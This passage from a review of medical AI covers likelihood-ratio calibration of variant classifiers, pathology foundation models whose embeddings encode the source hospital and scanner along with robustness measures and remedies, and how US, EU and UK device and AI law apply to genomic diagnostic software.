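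A likelihood ratio is valid for the variants it was measured on, whatever produced the score, so laboratories can calibrate a commercial tool whose developer keeps the model secret and compare tools on one scale. Calibration has also exposed errors, such as developers' cut-offs that were too low to count as evidence. Methods for inspecting models have no comparable record in variant classification, and their explanations can be wrong. Bergquist and colleagues argue against demanding a tool reliable enough to make a diagnosis alone, because almost no other single kind of evidence meets that standard. Requiring further evidence limits the harm one misleading score can do.

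Calibration is weakest where labels are scarce or where the labelled variants differ from the patient's. Rastogi (2025) reports that predictors trained on clinical databases often learn which genes have many pathogenic labels. Calibration would not reveal this problem. Suppose a classifier only distinguishes gene A from gene B, and A contains 90 of the 100 pathogenic variants and 10 of the 100 benign ones. The likelihood ratio for a high score would be 9, so every variant in A would receive moderate evidence of pathogenicity, including the benign ones.

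Calibrating on gene A alone would reveal the problem, because the ratio there would be 1. Most disease genes have too few labelled variants for that check, and inspecting the model could add the most for those genes. An auditor could remove the information that identifies the gene from the model's activations and check whether scores still differ between variants in that gene. The same kind of test could measure how much a score depends on conservation, which would give the cap on PP3 and PM1 a firmer basis.

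Calibration also applies only to the version of the tool that was tested. Pejaver and colleagues want laboratories to record the exact version and the raw score with each ClinVar submission. If a developer retrains a model, even a small shift in its scores could move variants across a cut-off, and the laboratory would have to recalibrate the model.

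## Pathology models that recognise the hospital

Unlike a variant classifier, which gives the same DNA change the same score until its developer retrains it, a pathology model can give the same tissue different scores. Its input is an image, which depends on how the laboratory cut, stained and scanned the tissue. Embeddings from pathology foundation models capture these differences so well that a simple classifier can usually identify the hospital the tissue came from.

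### From a slide to a diagnosis

A digital slide is too large for a network to process at once, so pathology models work on tiles. Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, used tiles of 512 by 512 pixels. At that size, a scan of 20,000 by 20,000 pixels yields about 1,500 tiles. The widely used model UNI2-h computes an embedding of 1,536 numbers for each one. A much smaller network, the aggregator, then combines the tile embeddings into one embedding for the slide. A common type takes a weighted average,

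z = Σ aₙhₙ

where hₙ is the embedding of tile n and the weights aₙ add up to 1. A final classifier turns z into a diagnosis. Developers usually leave the foundation model frozen and train only the aggregator and classifier, on slides whose only label is the overall diagnosis.

The weights help find small tumours. If 15 of 1,500 tiles contain tumour, a plain average gives them 1% of the total weight, while a trained aggregator can give them most of it. But the weights can't remove a shift that every tile shares. If a hospital's stain adds the same vector c to every tile's embedding, the weighted average also shifts by c, whatever the weights are.

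### How the laboratory marks the image

Most slides carry two dyes, haematoxylin and eosin, which colour cell nuclei blue-purple and most other structures pink. The exact shades depend on the dyes, the staining time and the thickness of the tissue section. Scanners also differ in their optics, resolution and image compression. In Camelyon, a dataset of lymph nodes from breast cancer patients, tiles from Utrecht are markedly more purple than tiles from Nijmegen. *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) shows this difference in sample images.

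Pretraining can encourage the network to encode differences in stain and scanner. In one common method, the network learns to produce matching embeddings for two crops of the same image. The crops share the same tissue, stain and scanner, and all three help the network match them.

Henriksen, Skrede and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology*, trained a simple classifier to recognise which of five scanners had produced a slide. When they tested it on slides from a different clinical trial, its average accuracy was at least 98.6% with each of eight foundation models.

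In some data, models may recognise a hospital largely by its scanner. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, examined how the model Phikon-v2 groups Camelyon tiles from five Dutch hospitals. Tiles from the three hospitals that used the same scanner formed a single cluster, while tiles from the other two, each with a different scanner, formed their own clusters. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the clusters' agreement with the hospital labels was 0.46, and their agreement with the tumour labels was 0.00.

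### Measuring which signal dominates

de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, introduced a robustness index. For every tile, they found the 50 other tiles with the most similar embeddings and calculated

R = neighbours of the same class / neighbours from the same hospital

with both counts added up over all tiles. A value above 1 means that similar embeddings more often share a cancer type than a hospital.

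Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, changed the index for their benchmark, PathoROB. They count only neighbours that match the tile in one respect but not the other:

RI = SO / (SO + OS)

SO is the number of neighbours with the same class but a different hospital, and OS is the number with a different class but the same hospital. The index runs from 0, where the hospital dominates, to 1, where biology dominates.

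Suppose a tumour tile from hospital A has these 10 nearest neighbours:

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour | 3 | 1 |
| Normal | 5 | 1 |

Four neighbours share the tile's class and eight share its hospital, so R is 0.5. RI is 1/(1 + 5), or 0.17. A classifier that takes a majority vote of the neighbours will label this tumour tile normal by six votes to four, with five of the six coming from the tile's own hospital. If the neighbourhood also contained 40 more tumour tiles from hospital A, R would rise to 44/48, or 0.92, but RI would stay at 0.17. R can therefore look reassuring just because many neighbours match the tile in both class and hospital.

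de Jong and colleagues tested ten foundation models on 2,000 tiles covering five cancer types and five medical centres. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. UNI2-h scored 0.93 and Phikon-v2 0.74. Even Virchow2's embeddings allowed a logistic regression to identify the centre with 96% accuracy, compared with 79% for the cancer type. The researchers also looked at the neighbours responsible for wrong classifications. With Phikon-v2, the closest of these came from the misclassified tile's own centre more than 95% of the time, although chance would give 20%.

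PathoROB extended the test to 20 models, 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), the scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, and models with more training data tended to score higher. Making the network larger seems to help less. *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (Yajnik, Asif and Minhas, 2026) applied 11 realistic image distortions to 12 pathology foundation models and found that medium-sized models withstood them as well as larger ones, or better. All the foundation models did better than older image networks.

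#### A margin for every tile

Grisi and colleagues object that PathoROB's index ignores many tiles. On Camelyon it considers only the 11 nearest neighbours, and if none of them is of type SO or OS, the tile doesn't count. Depending on the model, only 10 to 46% of tiles counted, so the index compares models on different tiles. Their alternative searches outwards from each tile until it has found five neighbours of each type, then calculates

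margin = (d_OS − d_SO) / (d_OS + d_SO)

where each d is the average distance to those five neighbours. With distances of 0.3 for OS and 0.2 for SO, the margin is 0.2, which is also Virchow2's median on Camelyon. A negative margin means that the hospital dominates.

The new measure barely changed the ranking of the models, with a rank correlation of 0.95 on Camelyon. But it also shows how many tiles lack a positive margin, which a good average can hide. That share ranged from 9% for GenBio-PathFM to 99% for Hibou-L.

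Grisi and colleagues also tested DINOv2-B, a model trained on ordinary photographs. It scored 0.56 on PathoROB's index for Camelyon, where an embedding with no information would score about 0.5. Twelve of the 20 pathology models scored lower, so pretraining on tissue images can make a model's embeddings reflect the hospital more than the tissue.

### When the hospital predicts the diagnosis

A classifier can learn to rely on the hospital information in an embedding when hospitals contribute different mixes of patients to the training data, for example when a specialist cancer centre supplies most of the tumours. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute that helped develop PathoROB, describes a classifier that confidently labelled a clearly malignant tile as normal because the tile came from a hospital it had associated with healthy tissue.

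Researchers can measure this risk by changing the mix of patients on purpose. They express the link between hospital and diagnosis as Cramér's V, which for two hospitals and two diagnoses is

V = √(χ²/M)

where M is the number of slides and χ² measures how far the counts depart from an even mix. Take 100 cancer slides and 100 benign ones, with 75 of the cancers and 25 of the benign slides from hospital A. An even mix would put 50 of each in A, so χ² = 4 × 25²/50 = 50 and V = √(50/200) = 0.5. A classifier that recognises only the hospital gets 75% of these slides right. On a test set with an even mix, it gets 50%.

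Carretero and colleagues raised V from 0 to 1 in the training data for six foundation models and kept the test data at 0. The four tasks covered skin, breast and lung cancer, and each used data from two hospitals. Performance fell consistently as V rose. Averaged over the tasks and all values of V, balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies on the two classes) ranged from 85% for CONCH with one aggregator to 65% for Kaiko's model with a different aggregator. These averages don't isolate the effect of V, because a model that is poor at the task even with evenly mixed data will also have a low average.

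Grisi and colleagues separated the loss from the starting point with

g(V) = [a(V) − a(0)] / [a(0) − 0.5]

where a(V) is the balanced accuracy after training at V, and 0.5 is chance. They averaged g over all values of V for four models that produce embeddings of whole slides, using 1,000 prostate biopsies from two centres. MOOZY lost 6.5% of its above-chance performance, PRISM 7.8%, TITAN 18.9% and Prov-GigaPath 24.5%. For a classifier that starts at 90% accuracy, a loss of 24.5% means an average of about 80%. In similar experiments on 20 tile-level models, those with higher margins lost less (rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.93), so a test of the frozen embeddings gives useful warning of this failure.

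### The same patient on different scanners

Henriksen and colleagues measured a more direct harm, which is that a patient's predicted outcome can change with the laboratory or scanner. They used eight foundation models to train classifiers that predict survival in early-stage colorectal cancer, then tested them on two tissue sections from each of 2,875 patients. A UK laboratory had prepared one section, and a Norwegian laboratory had stained the other and scanned it on five scanners. Two images from the same patient received the same prediction in about 80% of pairs with Hibou-L, 86% with Phikon-v2 and 90 to 93% with the other six models.

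Even in the best result, the choice of image would change the prediction in about 7 of 100 such pairs. Some of the disagreement between laboratories may be biological, because the two sections came from different parts of the tumour block. Tissue differences cannot explain disagreement between scans of a single section.

*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* reports more favourable results. It tested seven AI models on sarcomas, a rare and varied group of tumours, under controlled changes of stain and scanner. UNI2, Virchow and TITAN were fairly robust, particularly when the training data included a few slides with varied stains. A model can therefore encode the scanner strongly and still perform well on a task if the scanner did not help predict the labels in the training data.

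### What inspection adds

Two similarly accurate models can rely on different parts of a slide. *Harness Behavioural Analysis for Unpacking the Bio-Interpretability of Pathology Foundation Models* compares UNI and Prov-GigaPath on five tasks, including detecting cancer in lymph nodes. The two had similar accuracy, but training the aggregators concentrated attention on tissue regions that hardly overlapped between the models.

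This doesn't establish that either model was wrong, since a tumour and the inflamed tissue around it may both indicate the diagnosis. An auditor could remove the tiles with the most attention and check whether the prediction changes. But attention maps don't show whether a model relies on stain or scanner, because these affect every tile. A map can highlight the tumour even when the classifier's decision depends on the colour of the stain.

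An auditor could use a sparse autoencoder to look for features that encode the shade itself. The PLISM dataset, used in *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), is well suited to this because it contains 46 types of human tissue in 13 stains, each scanned on seven machines, with matching locations across all 91 images. The auditor could train the autoencoder on the tile embeddings and look for features that change with the scanner while the tissue stays the same. Ablating those features would then test whether a diagnostic model relies on them.

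### Remedies and their measured effects

#### Correcting colours and embeddings

Stain normalisation recolours every tile to match a standard. It doesn't correct differences in sharpness or compression, and it can remove colour that matters for the diagnosis. *Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation* (2026) reports that hospital signatures can dominate embeddings even after normalisation, and proposes using a large language model to produce more robust embeddings. Language may help, since the two models trained on both images and text had the most robust embeddings in Carretero and colleagues' comparison. But MUSK, which was also trained on both, scored only 0.37 on PathoROB's index for Camelyon.

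A different approach corrects the embeddings. ComBat, a method from genetics, estimates how each hospital shifts and stretches the numbers in an embedding and reverses the change. Carretero and colleagues tested it in 48 combinations of model, aggregator and dataset. ComBat lowered their combined measure of accuracy and robustness in 34 of them, and the average change over all 48 was a drop of 0.63 percentage points. It usually helped on Camelyon's lymph nodes, but it worsened the classification of breast cancer types in 11 of 12 combinations.

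A likely reason is that the correction removes some of the disease signal. If every cancer slide comes from hospital A and every benign slide from hospital B, no calculation on those slides can separate the differences due to hospital from those due to disease. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* reports that performance still dropped across medical centres when Kömen and colleagues combined stain normalisation with a correction of the embeddings.

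#### Retraining the foundation model

Filiot and colleagues, who work at the company Waiv, fine-tuned ten foundation models and raised their average PathoROB index from 0.72 to 0.87. The table shows five of the ten models.

| Model | Camelyon, before | Camelyon, after | Average of three datasets, before | Average of three datasets, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
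| UNI2-h | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.38 | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.81 |
| Phikon | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.63 |

Most models also improved on other benchmarks, but the older Phikon still favours the hospital on Camelyon. Waiv had not disclosed its method by September 2026, so nobody outside the company could repeat the work.

*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* offers an open alternative, called SPECTRA. It trains a small set of added weights on pairs of PLISM images that show the same tissue locations under different stains or scanners. Apart from some reweighting, the loss for location i is

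L = −log [exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ)]

where sᵢⱼ is the similarity between location i in one image and location j in the other, and τ is 0.07. The loss falls when a tile resembles its counterpart more than it resembles other tissue in the same image. All the candidates share a stain and a scanner, so recognising these doesn't help the network to find the match.

SPECTRA raised the PathoROB index of seven models by 0.05 to 0.37. These gains are somewhat optimistic, because the developers used the same index to decide when to stop training. Average AUROC on 38 slide-level tasks from another source rose for every model, by 0.009 to 0.038.

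The method also worsened calibration in four of the seven models. On one set of cancer classification tasks, accuracy measures fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of 5 points. The models may have lost a shortcut that had inflated their scores, or they may have lost real biological information, and the experiments can't show which. The developers did not test diagnostic accuracy.

#### Training a more consistent classifier

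Henriksen and colleagues kept the foundation models unchanged but trained the classifier differently. They used scans of the same section from several scanners and added two penalties to the loss, one for differences between matching tiles' representations and one for differences between the final scores. Agreement between scanners on survival rose above 95% for six of the eight models. A second task was to predict whether early colorectal cancer had spread to lymph nodes. With Virchow2, agreement on this task rose from 83% to 97%, and AUROC rose from 0.64 to 0.73.

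This is the strongest evidence for any of the remedies, because it concerns predictions for patients in an external trial. But every developer has to repeat the work for each product, using slides scanned on several machines. The best penalty strength also varied widely between models and tasks, and accuracy fell when the penalties were too strong.

#### Balancing the data and testing elsewhere

If developers take the same mix of diagnoses from every hospital, recognising the hospital no longer helps a classifier predict the diagnosis. This avoids the losses measured in the experiments with Cramér's V, though it may mean discarding many slides. But it doesn't prepare the classifier for a hospital outside the training data. When Grisi and colleagues trained a classifier on Prov-GigaPath's slide embeddings with a perfectly even mix from two centres, its balanced accuracy on 324 biopsies from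 a third source was 55%, close to guessing.

External validation revealed that failure but could not correct it. A good AUROC at one new hospital can also mislead. If a new scanner raises every patient's score by 0.1, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but a patient who would have scored 0.45 now scores 0.55 and crosses a threshold of 0.5. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* cites an experiment by Thiringer and colleagues in which scanning the same slides on different machines shifted calibration while AUROC stayed largely stable. External tests therefore need to report errors for each scanner at the threshold doctors will use.

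### Models on their way into products

BIFOLD says foundation models are starting to support cancer detection and other tasks in clinical workflows, but in its account of PathoROB it names no authorised product that contains one. It names Atlas 2, a foundation model that the company Aignostics released in January 2026 in collaboration with the Mayo Clinic, and cites PathoROB results as evidence of the model's robustness. Aignostics researchers helped create PathoROB, so results on an independent benchmark would be more convincing.

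A foundation model's index is also weak evidence about a product built on it. Carretero and colleagues found that changing the aggregator altered how robust the same embeddings were to a link between hospital and diagnosis. In Henriksen and colleagues' survival test, the least robust foundation model gave more consistent predictions with the added penalties than the most robust one did without them.

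## What the law requires in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom

A hypothetical product shows how the three legal systems differ. A company builds software around a frozen DNA foundation model, as Goodfire did with EVEE, and sells it to hospital laboratories. The software scores each of a patient's variants for pathogenicity and gives a geneticist a ranked list with a short written explanation of each score. In all three systems, the company's duties depend mainly on the software's stated use and very little on the type of network it contains.

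### United States

#### Device or exempt decision support

US law exempts some software that helps health professionals make decisions from regulation as a medical device. The software must meet all four conditions in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act:

1. Input: it does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from a measuring system such as a heart monitor or DNA sequencer.
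2. Information: it displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a test result or a clinical guideline.
3. Recommendation: it supports a health professional's decision and does not replace their judgement.
4. Review: it lets the professional check the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

The variant software fails the input condition. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), FDA guidance issued on 29 January, counts genetic sequences as patterns, including variant call format (VCF) files, which list the places where a patient's DNA differs from the reference. Software that works out the clinical relevance of such a pattern is a device. One of FDA's examples, a program that reads a VCF file and recommends approved treatments, is close to the invented product. Software that analyses pathology slides fails the same condition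 because the slides are medical images.

A program can rank diagnostic options and still be exempt, because the FDA accepts prioritised lists of them as recommendations. The FDA also exempts a program that takes a lung cancer patient's result from an authorised test of the gene EGFR, entered by a doctor, and lists the drugs approved for use with that test. The program must still meet the review condition, but its input is a single result with an established meaning.

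A website where a geneticist types in one variant and reads a precomputed score falls between these two examples. One variant is not a file of patterns, but the FDA still oversees software that uses genomic data not "well-understood and accepted" for the stated use. The relevance of a variant of uncertain significance is by definition not established, so a company that offered such a site for diagnosis would probably be selling a device.

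The guidance does not bind companies or courts. Congress did not define "pattern", and a company could argue that a variant file is a finished test result. This would be a considerable risk because the FDA has published an example that supports the opposite reading.

Lawyers disagree about how much the 2026 revision changed. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) describes a significant shift and notes that on 7 January the FDA also withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds no fundamental deregulatory shift. The disagreement hardly matters for the variant software. The FDA has said it will not enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, but only if the software meets the other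 conditions.

#### Review before sale and planned changes

A company would normally need FDA clearance or approval before selling this kind of device. In draft guidance of January 2025 on AI-enabled device software, the agency recommended that companies describe the model, where its data came from, how development data were kept separate from test data, how the model performs in subgroups of patients, and how it will be monitored after release. It also asked them to identify any pretrained model they had used. The company's submission would therefore identify the foundation model, although the company may know little about it beyond what the model's developer has published.

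Updates are particularly difficult for products built on someone else's model. In 2022 Congress created the predetermined change control plan, which lets the FDA authorise updates in advance, and the FDA issued final guidance on its use for AI in December 2024. In the plan, the company describes the changes it intends to make, the tests each change must pass, and the effect on benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new submission.

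For example, the company might plan to retrain its probe every year on new ClinVar labels. The plan could require each new version to score the same 2,000 locked variants and to stay within one percentage point of the old sensitivity at the fixed threshold. Replacing the foundation model is harder to plan for. The company cannot describe the training data or likely failures of a version that its developer has not yet released, so the FDA may well expect a new submission.

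#### Use in drug development

The same software might help a drug company choose patients for a trial. In separate draft guidance of January 2025, the FDA proposed seven steps for showing that an AI model is credible enough to support a decision about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality:

1. Define the question, such as which patients have a variant that the drug could act on.
2. Define the context of use, including whether a geneticist also reviews each patient.
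3. Assess the risk, which depends on how much the model influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be.
4. Plan how to establish the model's credibility for that use.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for that use.

If the score alone decides who receives a drug with severe side effects, the risk is high and the company needs stronger evidence. The same model carries less risk if two laboratory tests also confirm each patient's variant. The draft excludes drug discovery, so a company could use a single-cell model's attention scores to look for drug targets without following these steps. Both January 2025 documents were drafts, so a company should check for final versions before relying on their wording.

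#### Tests that a laboratory builds for itself

The law is less certain if a hospital laboratory builds the ranking software for its own genetic test. In May 2024, the FDA issued a rule that would have phased in device requirements for most laboratory-developed tests. A federal court in Texas vacated the rule on 31 March 2025, holding that such tests are professional services and not devices, and the FDA restored the earlier regulation that September. The case did not concern software that a company sells to laboratories, so the invented product remains subject to the FDA's guidance.

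The laboratory must hold a certificate under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA), which the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services administers. For a test it has developed, the laboratory must establish accuracy, precision, analytical sensitivity and specificity, and the range of results it can report. These measures show whether the test reads the patient's DNA correctly, but CLIA inspectors do not review clinical validity, such as whether a variant with a score of 0.98 causes disease.

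A laboratory with an accurate sequencing test could therefore satisfy CLIA even if its ranking program were poorly calibrated. The main checks on the program would be the laboratory director's judgement and professional standards such as the ACMG guidelines, which limit the weight given to a computed score.

### European Union

#### Device class and high-risk status

The EU's In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (IVDR) covers software that a manufacturer intends for obtaining medical information from human samples. It sorts products into classes A to D, with D the highest risk. Human genetic testing falls into class C, so the manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses products before sale. The manufacturer must also show scientific validity, analytical performance and clinical performance, which includes showing that a high score is linked to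 disease. CLIA does not require evidence of that link.

The AI Act adds further duties if the product is high-risk. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. The first, described in Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026), is that the system is a product covered by listed EU laws, which include the IVDR, or a safety component of one. The second is that the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. The variant software meets both because it is itself a product and falls into class C. A DNA model released only for scientific research does not, so Hassan and colleagues' review of genomic AI is too broad when it reports that the Act classifies genomic applications as high-risk.

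In July 2026 the EU narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude, for example, functions that only assist users or improve efficiency. This does not help the company, because its software is the whole product, not a component.

#### The dates after the Omnibus

The high-risk duties are not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It set two dates:

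- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as sorting emergency patients by urgency.
- 2 August 2028 for products covered by the laws in Annex I, including medical devices and in vitro diagnostics.

The second date applies to the variant software. Until then, the company still has to comply with the IVDR.

Products already on the market are exempt for longer. If the company lawfully sells at least one unit before the duties apply, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design, when all the duties apply. This gives the company a reason to launch early and leave the software unchanged, even if a newer foundation model would correct a known fault. The IVDR still requires it to deal with safety problems, but improvements that aren't needed for safety could become expensive.

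There may also be too few assessors. Notified bodies already designated under device law may assess high-risk AI, under certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in late January 2028, about six months before the duties apply to medical products, so notified bodies will need a separate designation under the AI Act by then.

#### What the four articles demand

The AI Act's main technical requirements would apply to the variant software as follows.

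| Article | Operative words | Consequence for the variant software |
|---|---|---|
| 10, data | Datasets must be "relevant, sufficiently representative" | Examine the training and test variants for gaps and bias, for example by ancestry |
| 13, transparency | Operation must be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" | Give laboratories instructions on accuracy, limits and the meaning of a score |
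| 14, human oversight | Overseers must be able "to correctly interpret the high-risk AI system's output" | Let the geneticist override the ranking, and warn about relying on it too much |
| 15, performance | "An appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" | State the accuracy measures in the instructions and maintain performance over time |

Article 10 leaves unclear whether the duty to examine data extends to pretraining data. The company can check the ClinVar variants it used to train its probe, but it may have no access to the trillions of DNA letters used in pretraining. The developer's description of that data may also be wrong, as it was for Nucleotide Transformer.

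Testing for bias by ancestry also requires sensitive personal data. The European Union added Article 4a, which lets developers of high-risk systems process such data for this purpose if other data would not be enough and they delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. The article also covers developers of other AI models, so the maker of a DNA foundation model could use it too, but it does not require those developers to look for bias.

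#### Reforms that could remove these duties

The Omnibus requires the European Commission, the EU's executive, to adopt rules by 2 August 2027 that limit specific AI Act duties where product law already gives equivalent protection. These can include the duties in Articles 10, 13, 14 and 15, so the rules could reduce what the four articles require of medical products.

The other change is a reform of device law that the Commission proposed on 16 December 2025. The proposal would also amend the AI Act's list of product laws in Annex I, according to the title of the UK Government's *Explanatory Memorandum for COM(2025) 1023*. Taylor Wessing explains that device law would become primary. The medical-device laws would move from Section A of the list to Section B. Most of the AI Act does not apply directly to products in Section B, so requirements like those in the four articles would have to come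 through device law.

The European Parliament had already tried to make this move through the Omnibus, and a large majority voted for it on 26 March (Medical Device Network, 2026). But EU governments, acting through the Council, wanted both sets of rules to apply in parallel, and they prevailed, according to the *AI Digital Health Newsletter* of MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association. The association now sees the reform of device law as its main opportunity.

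That reform is still a proposal. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that Parliament's public health committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026, by 28 votes to 3 with 6 abstentions. The committee wants to remove duplicate requirements for medical AI and have the Commission write tailored ones. The full Parliament expects to vote between 14 and 17 December, after which it can negotiate with the Council. EPR's *Cyprus Presidency of the Council of the EU Presents Progress Report* (2026) reports that in June the Council needed more work to reach its own position.

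Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that the Commission would move some software to lower risk classes and replace five-year certificates with continuing reviews based on risk. According to Calea Europeană, clinical data could include published studies that have not been peer-reviewed, and the committee wants some updates to no longer require a complete reassessment. Easier updates would help companies correct products built on foundation models, but accepting unreviewed studies is riskier in a field where much of the evidence is developers' own preprints.

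### United Kingdom

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in the UK. In Great Britain it applies the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which took their classification of diagnostic products from a 1998 EU directive. The directive lists the tests that need outside assessment, such as those for HIV and certain blood groups. Most genetic tests are not on the list. Under that scheme, the company could declare for itself that the variant software meets the requirements, register it with the MHRA and start selling it.

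The same product would need a notified body's certificate in the EU and in Northern Ireland, where the IVDR also applies. Great Britain accepts products with an EU certificate under transitional arrangements due to run until 30 June 2030, so a laboratory there may still get software that a notified body has examined. Since June 2025, manufacturers in Great Britain have had stricter duties to monitor products after sale and report serious incidents.

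In 2025 the MHRA set out plans to replace the old lists with risk-based classes similar to the EU's. Genetic software would then probably need an outside assessment. The agency planned to introduce the new regulations in 2026, so a company should check which version applies when it launches its product. In September 2025 the MHRA also set up a national commission on AI in healthcare, which was due to recommend a new framework in 2026.

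The UK's MHRA opened its AI Airlock in 2024 and has used it to study problems that the existing rules handle badly. Companies in the programme test real products with the MHRA and other specialists, for example to work out how to detect errors after release. Taking part does not authorise a product for sale. Through the programme, the agency can learn what evidence is practical for foundation models before it writes requirements, but the few companies that volunteer may not have the same problems as others.

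### Do these laws require explainability?

Information for users, technical documentation for regulators, and insight into how a model computed a particular result are different things, but people often conflate them when they claim that medical AI must by law be explainable.

| Legal regime | Information for users | Documentation for regulators | Insight into internal computation |
|---|---|---|---|
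| US, regulated device | Directions for use and warnings | Design, data and test results | No general requirement |
| US, exempt decision support | Plain-language basis for the recommendation | No submission before sale | Not required, though key variables should be clear |
| EU, AI Act from August 2028 | Instructions that help users interpret the output | General logic, design choices and test results | No explicit requirement |
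| Great Britain | Instructions for use | Technical file, available on request | No general requirement |

US law comes closest to imposing a duty to explain in the review condition for exempt software. The FDA recommends that companies provide a plain-language account of how they developed and tested the algorithm, a description of the data, the results of clinical studies, and a warning when a patient's input data are missing. It says doctors also benefit from seeing how the software applied its logic to the patient.

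In one of the FDA's examples, a program suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinics, but doctors cannot see which inputs it considers, how the developer separated training and validation data, or "the key variables that influenced the recommendations". The FDA treats the program as a device because doctors cannot review the basis for its recommendations.

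A company can still sell software that fails the review condition if it follows the rules for devices, which contain no general requirement to identify those key variables. A good explanation would not exempt the variant software, because it fails the input condition. A doctor could read every weight in the 11-measurement regression that Goodfire derived from the Alzheimer's model, but it would also be a device if a company sold it for diagnosis, because its input comes from DNA sequencing.

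Some software functions can't meet the review condition, however well the company explains them. The FDA does not exempt software for urgent decisions, because doctors tend to rely too much on automated suggestions, especially when they are in a hurry. One example would be a tool for choosing immediate treatment for a newborn in intensive care.

The AI Act comes closer to requiring an explanation, but its wording is about interpreting the system's output. A geneticist can interpret a score of 0.98 if the instructions state that such scores are, say, 20 times as common among pathogenic variants as among benign ones. The company gets that figure from calibration, without looking inside the network. Article 13 also requires information on the system's ability to help explain its output, but only "where applicable", so a company whose product has no such function could argue that the requirement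 doesn't apply.

Annex IV of the EU AI Act requires technical documentation on the general logic of the system and its main design choices. A company could write that a probe classifies variants from the activations of a frozen DNA model, and describe how it trained the probe. A regulator would learn how the system works in general, but not which activations led to one patient's score.

Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, but only for systems listed in Annex III. The variant software is high-risk through Annex I, so the Act does not give patients that right. EU data-protection law gives people information about the logic of some automated decisions, but mainly where no person is meaningfully involved, and here a geneticist reviews the ranking.

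Regulators or courts could still read the duty to make outputs interpretable more strictly, for example by deciding that a geneticist cannot interpret a score without knowing whether it reflects splicing, conservation or the gene's general reputation. Harmonised standards may settle this, but they are late. Even on a strict reading, a company could supply an unfaithful explanation, because none of these provisions specifically requires a test of faithfulness.

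### Where the rules leave gaps

#### One model inside many products

Regulators assess each product separately, even when many share one foundation model. Suppose 30 companies build diagnostic tools on the same frozen DNA model, and one finds that the embeddings mainly encode which gene a sequence comes from. That company has to address the problem in its own product. If the model's developer released it only for research, the developer may not know who the other 29 companies are and has no clear duty under device law to find out.

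The FDA lets suppliers file confidential technical information that device companies can refer to in their submissions. A model developer could file its documentation once for all the companies that use its model, but filing is voluntary. In the EU, the AI Act requires the product's developer to document its use of pretrained systems from third parties and, in most cases, to have a written agreement with the supplier. Suppliers that publish components under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the agreement unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

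That exception probably doesn't cover large biological models, though it should. The Commission's 2025 guidelines use an indicative test for general-purpose models, based on both the amount of computing used in training and the ability to generate language, or images or video from text. A model that generates only DNA does not meet that test, however large it is, even though Evo 2 might seem to fit the AI Act's own definition of a general-purpose model as one able to perform a wide range of tasks. The duties to document a general-purpose model and inform the companies that build on it would then not apply.

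#### Weights that change upstream

If the company runs the foundation model through another organisation's online service, that organisation could replace the weights at any time. Some variants' scores could then cross a threshold even though the company's own code had stayed the same, and the laboratory would have no sign that the weights were different.

All three systems make the seller of a medical product responsible for its performance, so the seller can't just blame a supplier. But they mostly leave the seller to work out how to detect changes in the supplier's model, and a change control plan helps only with changes the seller knows about. Keeping a local copy of the model with fixed weights avoids the problem. Where that is impossible, the seller could rescore a set of reference variants every day to check for changes.

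#### Research tools in the clinic

Medical device law in all three systems starts from the purpose the manufacturer states or promotes. Developers can therefore avoid device duties by offering a model for research, even though a hospital geneticist can still open it in a browser. A disclaimer would not protect a developer that advertised its model to hospitals for diagnosis. If the developer has not done so, the geneticist's decision to consult the model is largely a matter of professional practice.

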